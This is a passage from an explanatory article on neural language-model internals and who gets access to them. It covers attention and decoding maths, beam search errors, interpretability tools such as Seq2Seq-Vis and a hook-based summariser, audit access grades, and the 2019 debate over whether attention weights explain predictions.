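# Giving users access to hidden states, attention and decoding steps of neural language models

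## What a model computes besides its answer, and who might see it

A neural language model is a program that takes the beginning of a passage and computes how likely each word or word fragment is to come next. A second, much simpler procedure picks one, appends it to the passage and runs the model again. Chatbots, translation services and programming assistants produce their text this way. Users normally see only the finished text, although the program computes many other numbers while producing it. Researchers have built tools that display these numbers or let people alter them, and developers, auditors and governments disagree about who should have this access.

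### From text to the next token

*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" to look for an unstated intermediate step, from the song to Stevie Wonder and then from him to his mother. A correct completion gives only the mother's name. If the step through the singer happens, it happens in the model's internal numbers, which the output doesn't show.

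Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models, and used a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English and German together. Each token in the vocabulary has its own learned vector of numbers, called an embedding. The model passes this vector through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a new version of it. The version for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state, or 131,072 numbers for each token of the text.

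Many papers call the hidden state the "residual stream" because of how a transformer layer works. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) explains that the layer takes the hidden state and adds information to it. According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024), the layer first adds the output of an attention block, then the output of a feed-forward block. The feed-forward block handles each position in the text separately. Only attention moves information between positions, so anything the hidden state for "is" contains about the song must have come through attention.

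Each layer has several attention heads, which carry out the same operation with different learned numbers; the original transformer had eight per layer. For the token at position i, a head multiplies the hidden state by three learned matrices and obtains three shorter vectors: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. It then scores every position j up to and including i:

sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √dₖ

The dot product qᵢ · kⱼ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and dₖ is the number of entries in a key (64 in the original). If the entries of the query and the key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance dₖ, so without the division, long vectors would produce very large scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such scores make the gradients used in training extremely small.

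The head turns the scores into attention weights with a function called softmax, which makes any list of numbers positive and scales it to sum to 1:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ), where m runs over the positions 1 to i

The attention weight aᵢⱼ is a number from 0 to 1 that says how much position i draws on position j at that head. The head's output is the weighted sum Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, and another learned matrix brings this back to the length of the hidden state before the layer adds it. For all positions at once, the formula is

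Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

where the rows of the matrices Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and ᵀ turns the rows of K into columns so that every query meets every key. In a model that generates text from left to right, a mask sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. A prompt of 100 tokens still leaves each head with 5,050 weights.

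Because of the mask, only the last position can draw on the entire prompt, and the model predicts the next token from the hidden state there. It usually rescales this vector first and then multiplies it by an output matrix:

z = W h

Here h is the last hidden state, a column of d numbers. W has one row of d numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and z is a list with one entry per token. The entry zₜ is the logit of token t: its raw score, which can be negative and has no upper limit. Softmax then converts the logits into probabilities:

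pₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σᵤ exp(zᵤ), where u runs over the whole vocabulary

For a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Adding 5 to all three logits does not change these probabilities. Programs often report the log-probability, log pₜ, instead of pₜ, because the probability of a long sentence is a product of many small factors and logarithms turn that product into a sum.

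### Choosing among the candidates

At each step, the network outputs a list of probabilities, and a separate decoding method picks the token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different texts on different runs. Temperature is a setting that divides the logits before softmax. Higher temperatures bring the probabilities closer together, so sampling picks less probable tokens more often.

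Greedy decoding can choose a word that doesn't fit the word that should come next. *Seq2Seq-Vis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a system that picks "an" and then needs a word that begins with a consonant. Translation systems of that period addressed this with beam search, which keeps the K best partial outputs. At each step it extends all of them and keeps the K best results, and at the end it returns the complete output with the highest score.

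A small example shows how greedy decoding and beam search differ. Suppose the first word is either A, with probability 0.55, or B, with probability 0.45, and the best continuation has probability 0.40 after A and 0.90 after B. Greedy decoding takes A, the more probable first word, and ends with a sequence of probability 0.55 × 0.40 = 0.22. Beam search with K = 2 keeps both first words and returns the B sequence, which has probability 0.45 × 0.90 = 0.405. Sampling would produce that same sequence in about 40 runs out of 100. Beam search can still miss the most probable sequence, because with K = 2 it discards any sequence whose first word ranks third, however probable the continuation.

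The software computed a probability for each opening but discarded both, so someone who receives only the finished sentence cannot tell that A was more likely, or how close the two were.

Many recent models also generate a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before the answer. The trace consists of ordinary tokens produced by ordinary decoding, so users can read it without special tools if the provider chooses to show it to them.

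### Reading the internals and changing them

A person can't directly interpret the 4,096 unlabelled numbers in a hidden state. The most common tool for reading them is a probe, a small classifier trained to detect one property from hidden states. A simple probe computes σ(w · h + b), where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. To build a probe for a user's presumed age group, a researcher collects hidden states from conversations with known age labels and fits w and b until the output matches the labels. An accurate probe proves that the hidden states contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

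A researcher can also read hidden states without labels, by taking one from a middle layer and multiplying it by the output matrix as if it came from the last layer, which gives a ranking of words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* refines this method by estimating how a change in a middle layer shifts the tokens the model goes on to produce, averaged over a thousand prompts. In one example, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to count to five and introspect deeply. It output only a plain count to five, but reading its middle layers this way yielded "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the output, along with "thoughts" and "consciousness". The paper acknowledges that the method covers only concepts that fit into a single token, and that the readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

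Changing a value inside a model and watching the output gives better evidence about causes than only reading the value. A hook is a point in a model's computation where an outsider can read or replace a value. Steering means changing a model's output by altering its hidden states while it runs. The usual method replaces a hidden state h with h + αv, where v is a direction in the space of hidden states (for instance, the average for formal texts minus the average for casual ones) and α sets the strength. Steering leaves the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, unchanged, and its effect ends when the alteration stops. Fine-tuning continues the training and changes the weights.

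In the same work on Claude, the researchers intervened in this way by suppressing the part of the hidden states that their method reads. In Anthropic's summary, Claude "still interacted normally, but lost its higher-order cognitive functions". The paper says more mildly, and probably more accurately, that the model still produces fluent text but struggles with more complex internal reasoning. Either way, the experiment supports the claim that these numbers affect the result, which reading them alone could not do.

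Gehrmann, Strobelt and colleagues (2019), in *Visual Interaction with Deep Learning Models through Collaborative Semantic Inference*, use "hook" in a narrower sense. Their hooks are variables that the designers build into the model from the start, each with a meaning a user can understand, such as which words of a document belong in its summary. If x is the document, y the summary so far and z the hook variable, the model computes the next word as

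p(next word | y, x) = Σ_z p(next word | y, x, z) × p(z | y, x)

One network predicts z and another predicts the word from z. The paper compares z to a railway lever, which shows an onlooker which track the train will take and lets them switch it to the other. But someone has to design the model around z, whereas a programmer with the weights can attach an ordinary hook to almost any model after training. Seq2Seq-Vis, a debugger for translation models, uses ordinary hooks, which let users overwrite attention weights or force a particular word.

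### Grades of access

An outsider can do only as much of this as the developer's access allows. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes levels of access with terms from software testing and adds an intermediate level, "de facto white-box", in which outsiders may run any procedure on the model but may not take a copy.

| Grade | What the outsider can do | What stays closed |
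|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Write inputs and read outputs | All internals |
| Grey-box | Also use some internals, such as log-probabilities or hidden states | Whatever the provider leaves out |
| De facto white-box | Run any analysis or fine-tuning through an interface | Copying the weights |
| White-box | Read and change all weights, activations and gradients | Often the training data |

Activations are the values computed inside the network, including hidden states. Gradients measure how much an output would change if some internal number changed slightly. An open-weight model's parameters are available for anyone to download, so anyone with enough hardware to run the model has white-box access. A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, so the provider chooses the grade of access and can vary it by customer.

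The grades are less clearly separated than the table suggests. Casper and colleagues list the ability to fine-tune under white-box access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) places fine-tuning on one's own data under grey-box access and reserves white-box for those who can also rewrite the training objective. It also classifies observing activations as grey-box and altering them as white-box. It lists raw reasoning traces under black-box access, presumably because a trace is text that the model outputs, though a user whose provider withholds the trace has less than that grade of access.

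Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" for access to training data, source code, internal test results and similar material. Someone can have much of this access without seeing any hidden states. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) instead counts source code and the training procedure as part of white-box access. Its rule of thumb for all levels of access is that, resources aside, stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. This helps explain why auditors want stronger access and developers hesitate to grant it.

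Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, doubt that access to a model can be measured on a single scale. The phrase "spectrum of access" suggests that each step up makes every use of a model proportionally easier, which need not be true. Also, a person with access to one component can sometimes infer another that the developer meant to keep closed.

### Kinds of user

People who build tools for looking inside models have their own classification, based on who uses the tools. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) described three user roles in *LSTMVis* after meeting with a language-processing group and a computational biology group. Their tool displayed the hidden states of recurrent networks, an older design that processes a text one word at a time and computes each hidden state from the current word and the previous hidden state.

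- Architects develop new network designs or adapt existing ones, and know the internals well.
- Trainers apply a known design to data from a field in which they are expert; one example is a bioinformatician.
- End users apply a finished model to new material. They may know nothing about its training, and mainly want to explain a result or find out what went wrong.

The examples of end users in 2016 were data scientists and product engineers, whom most people today would consider specialists. Three years later, Gehrmann and colleagues kept the three names but described end users as people who have a task to do and may not know how the model works. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash or a lease fits that description much better than the earlier examples do. The early tools served this group least. *LSTMVis* was for architects and trainers and left end users to future work. The scheme sorts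 people by what they need from a model, on the assumption that they mean its developer no harm, so it leaves out auditors, competitors and attackers.

### The question

Kembery and colleagues describe governing access as deciding which groups should have what kind of access to which parts of a model, and under what circumstances. For hidden states, attention weights, probabilities, rejected candidates and reasoning traces, there are three main reasons to give access and four to withhold it. People who can see intermediate results may find errors that don't show in the finished text. People who can change them keep some control over a process that would otherwise run without them; Gehrmann and colleagues argue that users who rely on the output alone give up their agency. Outsiders with deeper access can also check a developer's claims for themselves, which, according to Charnock and colleagues,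 makes it less likely that a dangerous capability goes unnoticed. The first reason to withhold access is the risk of theft. Internals can reveal how a model is built, and the more a provider returns, the more material a rival has for distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. Second, internals can leak private text or help an attacker get past safeguards. Third, providing and supervising access costs money and takes staff time. Fourth, people may misread what they see and mistake a number for an explanation.

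## Debugging a translation and steering a summary

Strobelt and colleagues built Seq2Seq-Vis to help people who train translation models find out why a model produced a wrong sentence. In a case the press reported in 2017, such an error led to a wrongful arrest after Facebook's system translated "good morning" as "attack them". With older rule-based systems, an analyst could find the rule that caused the error, look up the examples behind it and try another rule. A neural network has no such list of rules, so the group wanted to let analysts do something comparable with hidden states, attention weights and rejected candidates.

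### The missing word

Their main example is the German sentence "Die längsten Reisen fangen an, wenn es auf den Straßen dunkel wird", which means "The longest journeys begin, when it gets dark in the streets". A model they had trained on a small German–English dataset translated it as "The longest journey begins, when it gets to the streets". The English is fluent but omits "dunkel" (dark), and a user can't tell why from the output alone.

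This kind of translation model has two networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads the whole German sentence and computes a hidden state for each word, which also depends on the surrounding words. The decoder has its own hidden states and writes the English sentence one word at a time. At each step, attention weights the German words by how much they matter for the next English word. The model then computes a probability for every English word, and beam search chooses among the candidates. The error could have come from any of these five stages, and the analyst in the example checks them in order.

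For the encoder, the tool compares the hidden state of "dunkel" with states stored from the training data and lists the 20 closest, each with its sentence. Most belong to forms of "dunkel", with a few strays such as "db", so the encoder seems to have handled the word normally. In the decoder, the states at "gets" and "streets" lie close together and share neighbours, and in the neighbouring sentences the word that follows is "dark", "darker" or "darkness". The attention display has a thick line from the position after "gets" to "dunkel", which means a high weight on the correct German word. (This last check assumes that attention matches words with their translations. In a German–English system that Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, examined, the highest weight fell on the expected word only 14.9% of the time, although the translations were good.)

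The problem appears at the prediction stage. After "gets", the model gave "to" a slightly higher probability than "dark". Beam search is meant to handle such close calls, but "dark" doesn't appear in the tool's drawing of the search tree. Beam search can drop even the second most likely word at a position, because it keeps only the K highest-scoring partial translations overall.

The analyst now clicks on "dark" in the list of candidates. The tool locks the translation up to and including that word and continues beam search from there, and the model produces the correct sentence. Strobelt and colleagues conclude that the most likely cause was a search error from too narrow a beam.

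Only the click changed anything inside the model. The neighbour lists show that certain states resemble others, but as with a probe, the information may be present without the model using it. The click shows that the model can finish the sentence correctly once it has the right word. A search error in the strict sense also requires the correct sentence to have a higher total probability than the one the system returned. Strobelt and colleagues state that it does, but the repair is not evidence for this because it would have worked either way. Since the network ranked "to" above "dark", better training might also have produced the correct sentence with the same narrow beam.

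### What the tool needs from the model

Because people can't read a hidden state directly, the neighbour view shows training sentences that produced similar states, which anyone who knows the language can read. Before the analysis starts, a script runs 50,000 training sentences through the model, saves the hidden states and builds an index that can quickly find the stored vectors with the largest dot products with a given state. LSTMVis, the group's earlier tool for recurrent networks, already searched the training data for passages with similar hidden-state patterns, and it also drew the hidden-state values as line charts. The group tried such charts in Seq2Seq-Vis, but the domain scientists they consulted rejected them as too noisy.

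The neighbours are most informative where the right answer is known. In a test model that converts dates such as "March 25, 2000" into "2000-03-25", the analyst looks at the hidden state after the letters "Ma" in "May". Its neighbours divide almost equally between "May" and "March", which is correct because both months begin with "Ma". In an under-trained English–German model that wrote "in Stuttgart in Stuttgart", the same view showed the decoder's states returning to nearly the same place. The analyst could break the loop by forcing a different word.

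All of this requires the model's weights and a good part of its training data. The group also had to extend OpenNMT, the open-source translation software on which it built the tool, to give easy access to hidden states, attention values and the contents of the beam. Those changes only let users read the values. To let users intervene, the group had to modify how the software handles a translation request so that it would accept a forced beginning or a set of attention weights chosen by the user. The group controlled its own copy of the model, but extracting the same values from a running service with many customers brings additional difficulties.

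The evidence that the tool helps is a set of worked examples its makers chose. Two months after release, they counted more than 5,500 page views and 156 GitHub stars, and the most common request was support for other software frameworks. These figures measure interest. Strobelt and colleagues didn't compare analysts with and without the tool, so we don't know whether it helps people find errors faster or more reliably.

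### Why a wider beam can make translations worse

The diagnosis of "dunkel" suggests raising K, which helps up to a point. *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures* (2017) reports an increase from 20.66 to 21.55 BLEU when K rises from 1 (greedy decoding) to 3. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many word sequences it shares with a human reference. In the same experiments, well-tuned beams gained more than one point, but very large ones did worse.

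Koehn and Knowles tested University of Edinburgh systems on eight language pairs. In almost every case, translations got worse once the beam exceeded an optimal size, mainly because wider beams produced shorter translations. The optimal size ranged from 4 for Czech–English to about 30 for English–Romanian. *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018) describes the problem as widely observed for beams beyond 5 or 10. In 2019, Cohen and Beck also found it in image captioning and summarisation, according to *Leveraging Sentence Similarity in Natural Language Generation* (2019).

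A wider beam can produce worse translations even though it finds sentences that the model rates as more probable. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a review of the field, explains this by separating search errors from model errors. A search error occurs when the decoder misses the translation with the highest score, and a model error occurs when the network gives a worse translation the higher score. A wider beam reduces search errors, which can expose model errors.

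Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, measured how serious the model errors were. They wrote a search procedure that is guaranteed to find the most probable translation. Every added word lowers the total log-probability, so the program can abandon any partial sentence that scores below the best complete one found so far. The search is far too slow for everyday use, but they ran it on all 2,169 sentences of an English–German test set.

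| Decoding method | BLEU | Sentences where it missed the most probable output | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, K = 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty, containing only the end-of-sentence token. This was true of nearly all sentences longer than 40 tokens. With a stronger version of the model, the empty translation was still the most probable in 25.8% of cases. Beam search avoided the empty translation because it often failed to find the most probable output. Even a beam of 100, which was ten times slower than a beam of 10, missed it 53.62% of the time.

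This is partly because a translation's probability shrinks with each token. Suppose the right translation has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8. Its total probability is 0.8²⁰, or about 0.012, so an empty translation is more probable if the model gives an immediate end of sentence a probability of 0.02. A beam of 2 drops the empty translation at the first step if at least two opening words have probabilities above 0.02. A much wider beam keeps it and finally selects it as the most probable candidate. This explanation is incomplete, though, because a well-calibrated model would give an empty translation a probability far below 0.02.

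The usual correction, length normalisation, divides a sentence's log-probability by its length. It improved translations in five of the eight language pairs Koehn and Knowles tested and moved most of the best beam sizes to between 30 and 50, but quality still fell with larger beams. Stahlberg and Byrne combined it with exact search on about half of their test set. The translations were roughly the right length but scored 36.4 BLEU, compared with 37.0 for an ordinary beam of 10 without the correction. They conclude that standard translation models need "just the right amount of beam search errors", and call this highly unsatisfactory.

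*Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) gives an exact list of a model's ten most probable translations for one sentence, in which the empty output ranks first and the best translation ranks tenth. Drawing a larger search tree would show the analyst the best translation, but the decoder would still return the empty output.

Even so, a larger K may well have corrected the translation of "dunkel". Strobelt and colleagues distinguish this local repair from a global fix, which they leave for later. An analyst who sees a good candidate outside the beam can't infer that the whole system needs a wider beam. She would have to rerun a test set and look at the sentences that got worse.

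In more recent systems, the benefit of a wider beam varies by language. Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, translated from English into 124 languages with beams of 1, 3, 5 and 7. Roughly half of the languages benefited from the widest beam. The researchers could not predict which ones from properties such as word order and the complexity of word forms, although these properties did predict how much more probable the outputs became.

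*Unfragmenting Nawatl NMT* (2026) gives a clear case for widening the beam. The developers' system, which translates a variety of Nawatl, an indigenous language of Mexico, cut some short inputs off in the middle of a word. They first blamed the conversion of the model to less precise numbers, but the fault persisted at every precision they tried. Raising K from 4 to 8 removed all the cut-off words in their test set of short forms. With the narrower beam, the search had been stopping too early, before the complete words could outscore the fragments. The deployed system now uses K = 8, and the developers rerun a set of checks after each conversion.

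### Search trees as a workspace

Seq2Seq-Vis shows the search tree as one display among several. Later tools make it the main display and apply it to general language models. *Revealing the Unwritten* (Spinner, Kehlbeck and colleagues, 2023) examines how much of interest the discarded branches contain. The researchers gave two three-billion-parameter models prompts on topics such as countries that matter to the world economy, then counted the relevant words in each branch, in this case country names. In one tree, the branch that became the output had four relevant words, and the next two branches had five each. Beams wider than 4 rarely added much. However, more relevant words don't necessarily make a better text, and two small models are weak evidence for a general rule.

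Their worked examples are more persuasive. The researchers asked one model about red berries that grow on small green bushes, and "raspberries" was not among its top three candidates. When they added the instruction "Do not use the word 'raspberries'", the word moved to first place. A user who saw only the second answer might have concluded that the model ignored the instruction, but comparing the trees suggests that mentioning the word made it more likely.

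The same group tested the tool with ten people in *generAItor* (Spinner, Kehlbeck and colleagues, 2024). Six non-experts wrote text with GPT-2, a 2019 model, and four computational linguists looked for biases and problems with negation in a newer model. All ten found the tool easy or intuitive to use. The non-experts said the tree helped them spot repetitions and gave them ideas, but they complained about the manual effort, and one felt the model was "working against him" when he tried to steer it. The sessions lasted less than an hour and had no control group, so they don't show that the tool helped anyone write better text or find more biases than a plain list of outputs would have.

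One of the linguists raised a problem that affects every display of top candidates. If many words have similar, low probabilities, the tree still shows only a few of them, so readers may think there were three or four options when there were hundreds. The linguist suggested showing the distribution over the top 500 on request. *generAItor* claims that the tree neglects no important information because it represents the search algorithm directly. The tree does represent the search, but the search discards nearly all candidates, so this claim is hard to reconcile with the linguist's point.

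A given system may not use beam search at all. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes sampling as the more common choice for open-ended text, because it produces more varied output. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, still recommends beam search for translation and summarisation, where the length of the output is fairly predictable, but considers it less suitable for dialogue and stories. Running time may also be a factor. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), which looks for memorised book passages in Meta's Llama 2 models, reports that doubling the beam width roughly doubles the running time. Beam search remains most established in translation, though Hirak and colleagues observe that the best translation systems are now general language models prompted to translate.

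A beam search tree shows which continuations a model gives high probability after a given beginning. This can help an analyst study bias or sensitivity to wording, but if a chatbot samples its replies, the tree doesn't record how a particular reply was generated. To debug that reply, the analyst needs the probabilities from the run that produced it.

### Building a hook into a summariser

Forcing a word repairs a sentence only if someone already knows which word is missing. It also doesn't let the user control larger decisions, such as which parts of a document to include in its summary. Strobelt and colleagues ended their work on Seq2Seq-Vis by asking model designers for "open models with hooks for observation and modification of model internals". A year later, Gehrmann and colleagues, an overlapping team, designed a summariser around such a hook. They call the approach collaborative semantic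 inference.

The earlier formula for such models sums over the possible values of a hook variable z, which one network predicts and another uses to predict the next word. In the summariser, x is the article, y is the summary so far and z is a list of 0-or-1 tags t₁, …, tₙ, one for each word of the article. The summariser either generates a word from its vocabulary or copies one from the article, and it may copy word i only if tᵢ = 1. A hook network estimates from the article which words should be tagged 1, and the prediction network writes the summary under that restriction. The designers chose this division because studies of human summarisers describe the same two steps, first selecting content and then rephrasing it.

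Forward inference goes from the article and its tags to a summary. When a user deselects a sentence of the article, the program sets the probability of that sentence's tags to zero, so the model can no longer copy from it. The model could still generate the same words from its vocabulary, so the sentence's content is only less likely to appear in the summary.

Backward inference goes the other way. Given an article and a finished summary, it estimates which words of the article the summary used, written p(t | x, y). In principle this follows from the two networks by Bayes' rule, but an exact calculation would have to consider every possible combination of tags, and an article of 400 words has 2⁴⁰⁰ of them. The group trained a separate network for the purpose. For article word i, with vector xᵢ, this network computes attention weights aₖ over the words of the summary, forms the weighted sum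 cᵢ = Σₖ aₖyₖ of their vectors, and passes both vectors to a small classifier:

p(tᵢ = 1 | x, y) = σ(W₂ tanh(W₁[xᵢ, cᵢ] + b₁) + b₂)

The matrices W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ are learned. Because this network works independently of the summariser, it can also analyse sentences the user wrote, and its result is a second model's estimate of which passages a summary draws on. The summariser made no internal decision about a sentence the user typed, so Gehrmann and colleagues claim too much when they present the result as exposing the summariser's internal decisions.

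The paper demonstrates the interface with an invented user, Anna, who summarises a news article about water on Mars. She selects the whole text and asks for three sentences. The program writes them and underlines in red the passages they appear to use, and she sees that one long sentence of the article has become two in the summary. She restricts the model to the underlined passages and asks for another sentence. She doesn't like the result, which is about the loss of water over billions of years, so she deletes it, deselects the article sentence that influenced it most, and tries again. The new sentence is about the water in the polar ice caps, and she keeps it.

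Next Anna types "the water is", and the model completes the sentence with the claim that the water "is very likely wet" for longer than scientists had believed. She corrects the verb's tense and accepts the rest. Finally, she picks an article sentence with no underlining, about an ocean roughly a mile deep, and has the model summarise that too, which brings the summary to six sentences.

This works well as a demonstration of control. Each of her choices has a visible effect, and she can see which parts of the article she hasn't covered. But the sentence about wet water is close to nonsense; the original point was presumably that Mars had been wet. The interface correctly shows her which passage the sentence came from but doesn't warn her that its meaning has changed. The authors apparently didn't notice the error or didn't mind it. A hook gives the user control over the decision it represents,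 here the choice of content, but errors in the wording need another kind of check.

### What the hook costs its developers

Gehrmann and colleagues warn that each latent variable makes training harder and may reduce the model's performance, and that too many hooks may overwhelm users. They therefore used only one, and performance didn't suffer. They report that the network that selects content significantly improved fully automatic summaries. This one case doesn't show what would happen with five hooks, or with a variable that helps the user but not the task.

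The backward network caused more trouble. The first version had good accuracy, but its highlights in the interface were useless to the user. The group had to train a different network with much higher performance before the highlights matched what people expected. They discovered the problem only because they had built the interface, and a team that evaluated the network by accuracy alone would have shipped the first version.

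Other difficulties arose when people used the model. When they asked for long summaries in one go, the quality dropped, because the training data rarely contained summaries of more than three sentences. The designers therefore had users start with a short draft and add one sentence at a time. An interface can also require something the model may be unable to do. Gehrmann and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a poetry assistant that must rhyme with whatever the user types. Solving such problems requires specialists in machine learning, visualisation and interaction design to work together throughout, and the result fits only one task. Without giving figures, the group expects later projects to cost less because much of the technique carries over, and argues that companies which use an application for years may recover their investment.

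Simple hooks can reach many people. Gehrmann and colleagues cite Google Translate, which had recently begun to offer both a feminine and a masculine translation where the original leaves the gender open, as Turkish often does. Users don't need to know anything about the model to pick one. This hook has two settings and an obvious meaning, but the content of a summary is harder to represent, and for an open-ended chatbot it isn't clear which variables a designer should choose. GenNI, a later tool from some of the same people, lets users state constraints on the text in advance. In *generAItor*, Spinner and colleagues object that GenNI's users must know beforehand what they want to control, since they can't intervene while the model is generating text.

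It is still unknown whether people do better work with such an interface. Internal tests led Gehrmann and colleagues to merge several views of the article into one, but they report no controlled comparison with an ordinary summariser and a text editor. They also warn against judging these systems by speed and accuracy alone. An interface that shows the content a model has learned to weight heavily may lead users to consider the same content important, and those two measures would not detect this influence.

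## Whether attention weights explain a prediction

Seq2Seq-Vis lets users edit attention weights, but many tools only display them, shading each input word by its weight. Readers tend to assume the darkest words are the reasons for the output. In 2019, two groups of researchers disagreed about whether the weights justify that assumption. If even attention maps, which look easy to understand, mislead people, giving users access to a model's internals may not help them understand the model.

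### The case against attention maps

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested small models on three kinds of task: sorting texts into classes (such as positive and negative film reviews, or hospital discharge summaries with and without a diabetes code), answering questions about a passage, and judging how one sentence relates to another. Their main model was a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions. A single attention layer gives each word's hidden state hₜ a weight aₜ, and for two classes the prediction is

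ŷ = σ(θ · Σₜ aₜhₜ)

where θ is a list of learned numbers. If the weights explained the prediction, Jain and Wallace reasoned, words with high weights should also matter by other measures, and very different weights should produce a different prediction.

The first test compared how attention ranks the input words with how two other measures rank them, the prediction's gradient for each word and the change in the prediction when the word is left out. Agreement was measured with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two measures put the words in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. With a simpler network that processes each word separately, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84.

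This difference suggests that much of the problem comes from the recurrent network. Its hidden state at "was" also contains information about neighbouring words, but the map shades only "was". Jain and Wallace acknowledge that neither gradients nor word removal is a ground truth, and that many irrelevant words could lower τ artificially. But on all but one dataset, gradients and word removal agreed with each other more than with attention, so noise is probably not the only cause.

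The second test changed the attention weights while keeping the hidden states fixed. It first shuffled the weights at random, then used a program to search for the weights that differed most from the originals while keeping the prediction within 0.01 of its original value (0.05 for question answering). In one negative film review, the model attended mainly to "waste". The search found weights that attended to "was" instead, and the output was 0.01 both times. Such alternatives existed for a large share of the texts. Discharge summaries of diabetic patients were an exception, probably because a few words in them are enough to determine the answer.

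### Two words with nearly equal vectors

A small example shows how attention can move without changing the output. Suppose a model estimates the probability that a review is negative, and the words "dull" and "tedious" have the hidden states h₁ = (2.0, 1.0) and h₂ = (2.0, 1.1). With θ = (1, 1), their scores are 3.0 and 3.1. If "dull" gets a weight of 0.9 and "tedious" 0.1, the combined score is 3.01 and the probability is σ(3.01) = 0.953. With the weights swapped, the score is 3.09 and the probability 0.956. In general, moving an amount δ of attention from the first word to the second changes the score by

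δ θ · (h₂ − h₁)

which is tiny whenever the vectors are nearly equal.

So a map that shades only "dull" gives no reason to think that "tedious" is less able to produce this prediction. The weights can still change the prediction, however. If a third word, "film", has the hidden state (−1, 0) and gets a weight of 0.9, while "dull" and "tedious" get 0.05 each, the probability drops to 0.36.

Two hidden states can also be alike for different reasons. "Dull" and "tedious" mean nearly the same thing, so either word would be enough. The states for "waste" and "was", which differ in meaning, may be alike because a recurrent network copied information from one position to the other, in which case both attention maps depend on the same word. Distinguishing these cases requires deleting a word and running the whole network again, because a search that keeps the hidden states fixed can't tell them apart.

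### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the search. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace bypassed those parameters and searched for new weights separately for each text. The film reviews average 179 tokens, so the search could adjust about 179 weights to match a single output number. Its success shows that other weights would have given the same output for that text, but calling the trained pattern arbitrary would require one model that produces such weights for all texts.

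Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on the two-class tasks. First, they set all attention weights equal. This hardly affected performance on two news datasets, so the models did not need attention there, and those tasks provide little evidence about whether attention explains predictions. Second, they trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values. In some cases, such as discharge summaries for patients without diabetes, this difference alone made the attention patterns vary a good deal, which makes the alternative patterns found by the search seem less remarkable.

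Third, they trained a rival model to match the original's predictions on a whole dataset while moving its attention as far away as possible. Its training minimised

(difference in predictions) − λ × (difference in attention)

where λ sets how much the second term counts. On film reviews, the rival's predictions differed from the original's by 0.014 on average, and its attention patterns by 0.405 on a scale that ends at about 0.69. So rival models exist, but their attention can't move as far without affecting the predictions as the separate searches had suggested.

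The fourth test gave the attention weights to a simple model that processes each word without its context. If the weights are higher for important words, they should help this model too. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
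| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Rival model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on every dataset, while the rival's weights usually did harm. This is good evidence that ordinary training produces weights that carry information about the words, but weaker evidence about how the recurrent model reached its prediction. A rival that attends to "was" may be using information about "waste" held in the hidden state at that position, which isn't available to a model that sees only the word "was".

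Wiegreffe and Pinter also concede that the rival models should make people hesitate to look to attention for the one true explanation of a prediction. They conclude that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what people want from one.

### Faithful and plausible displays

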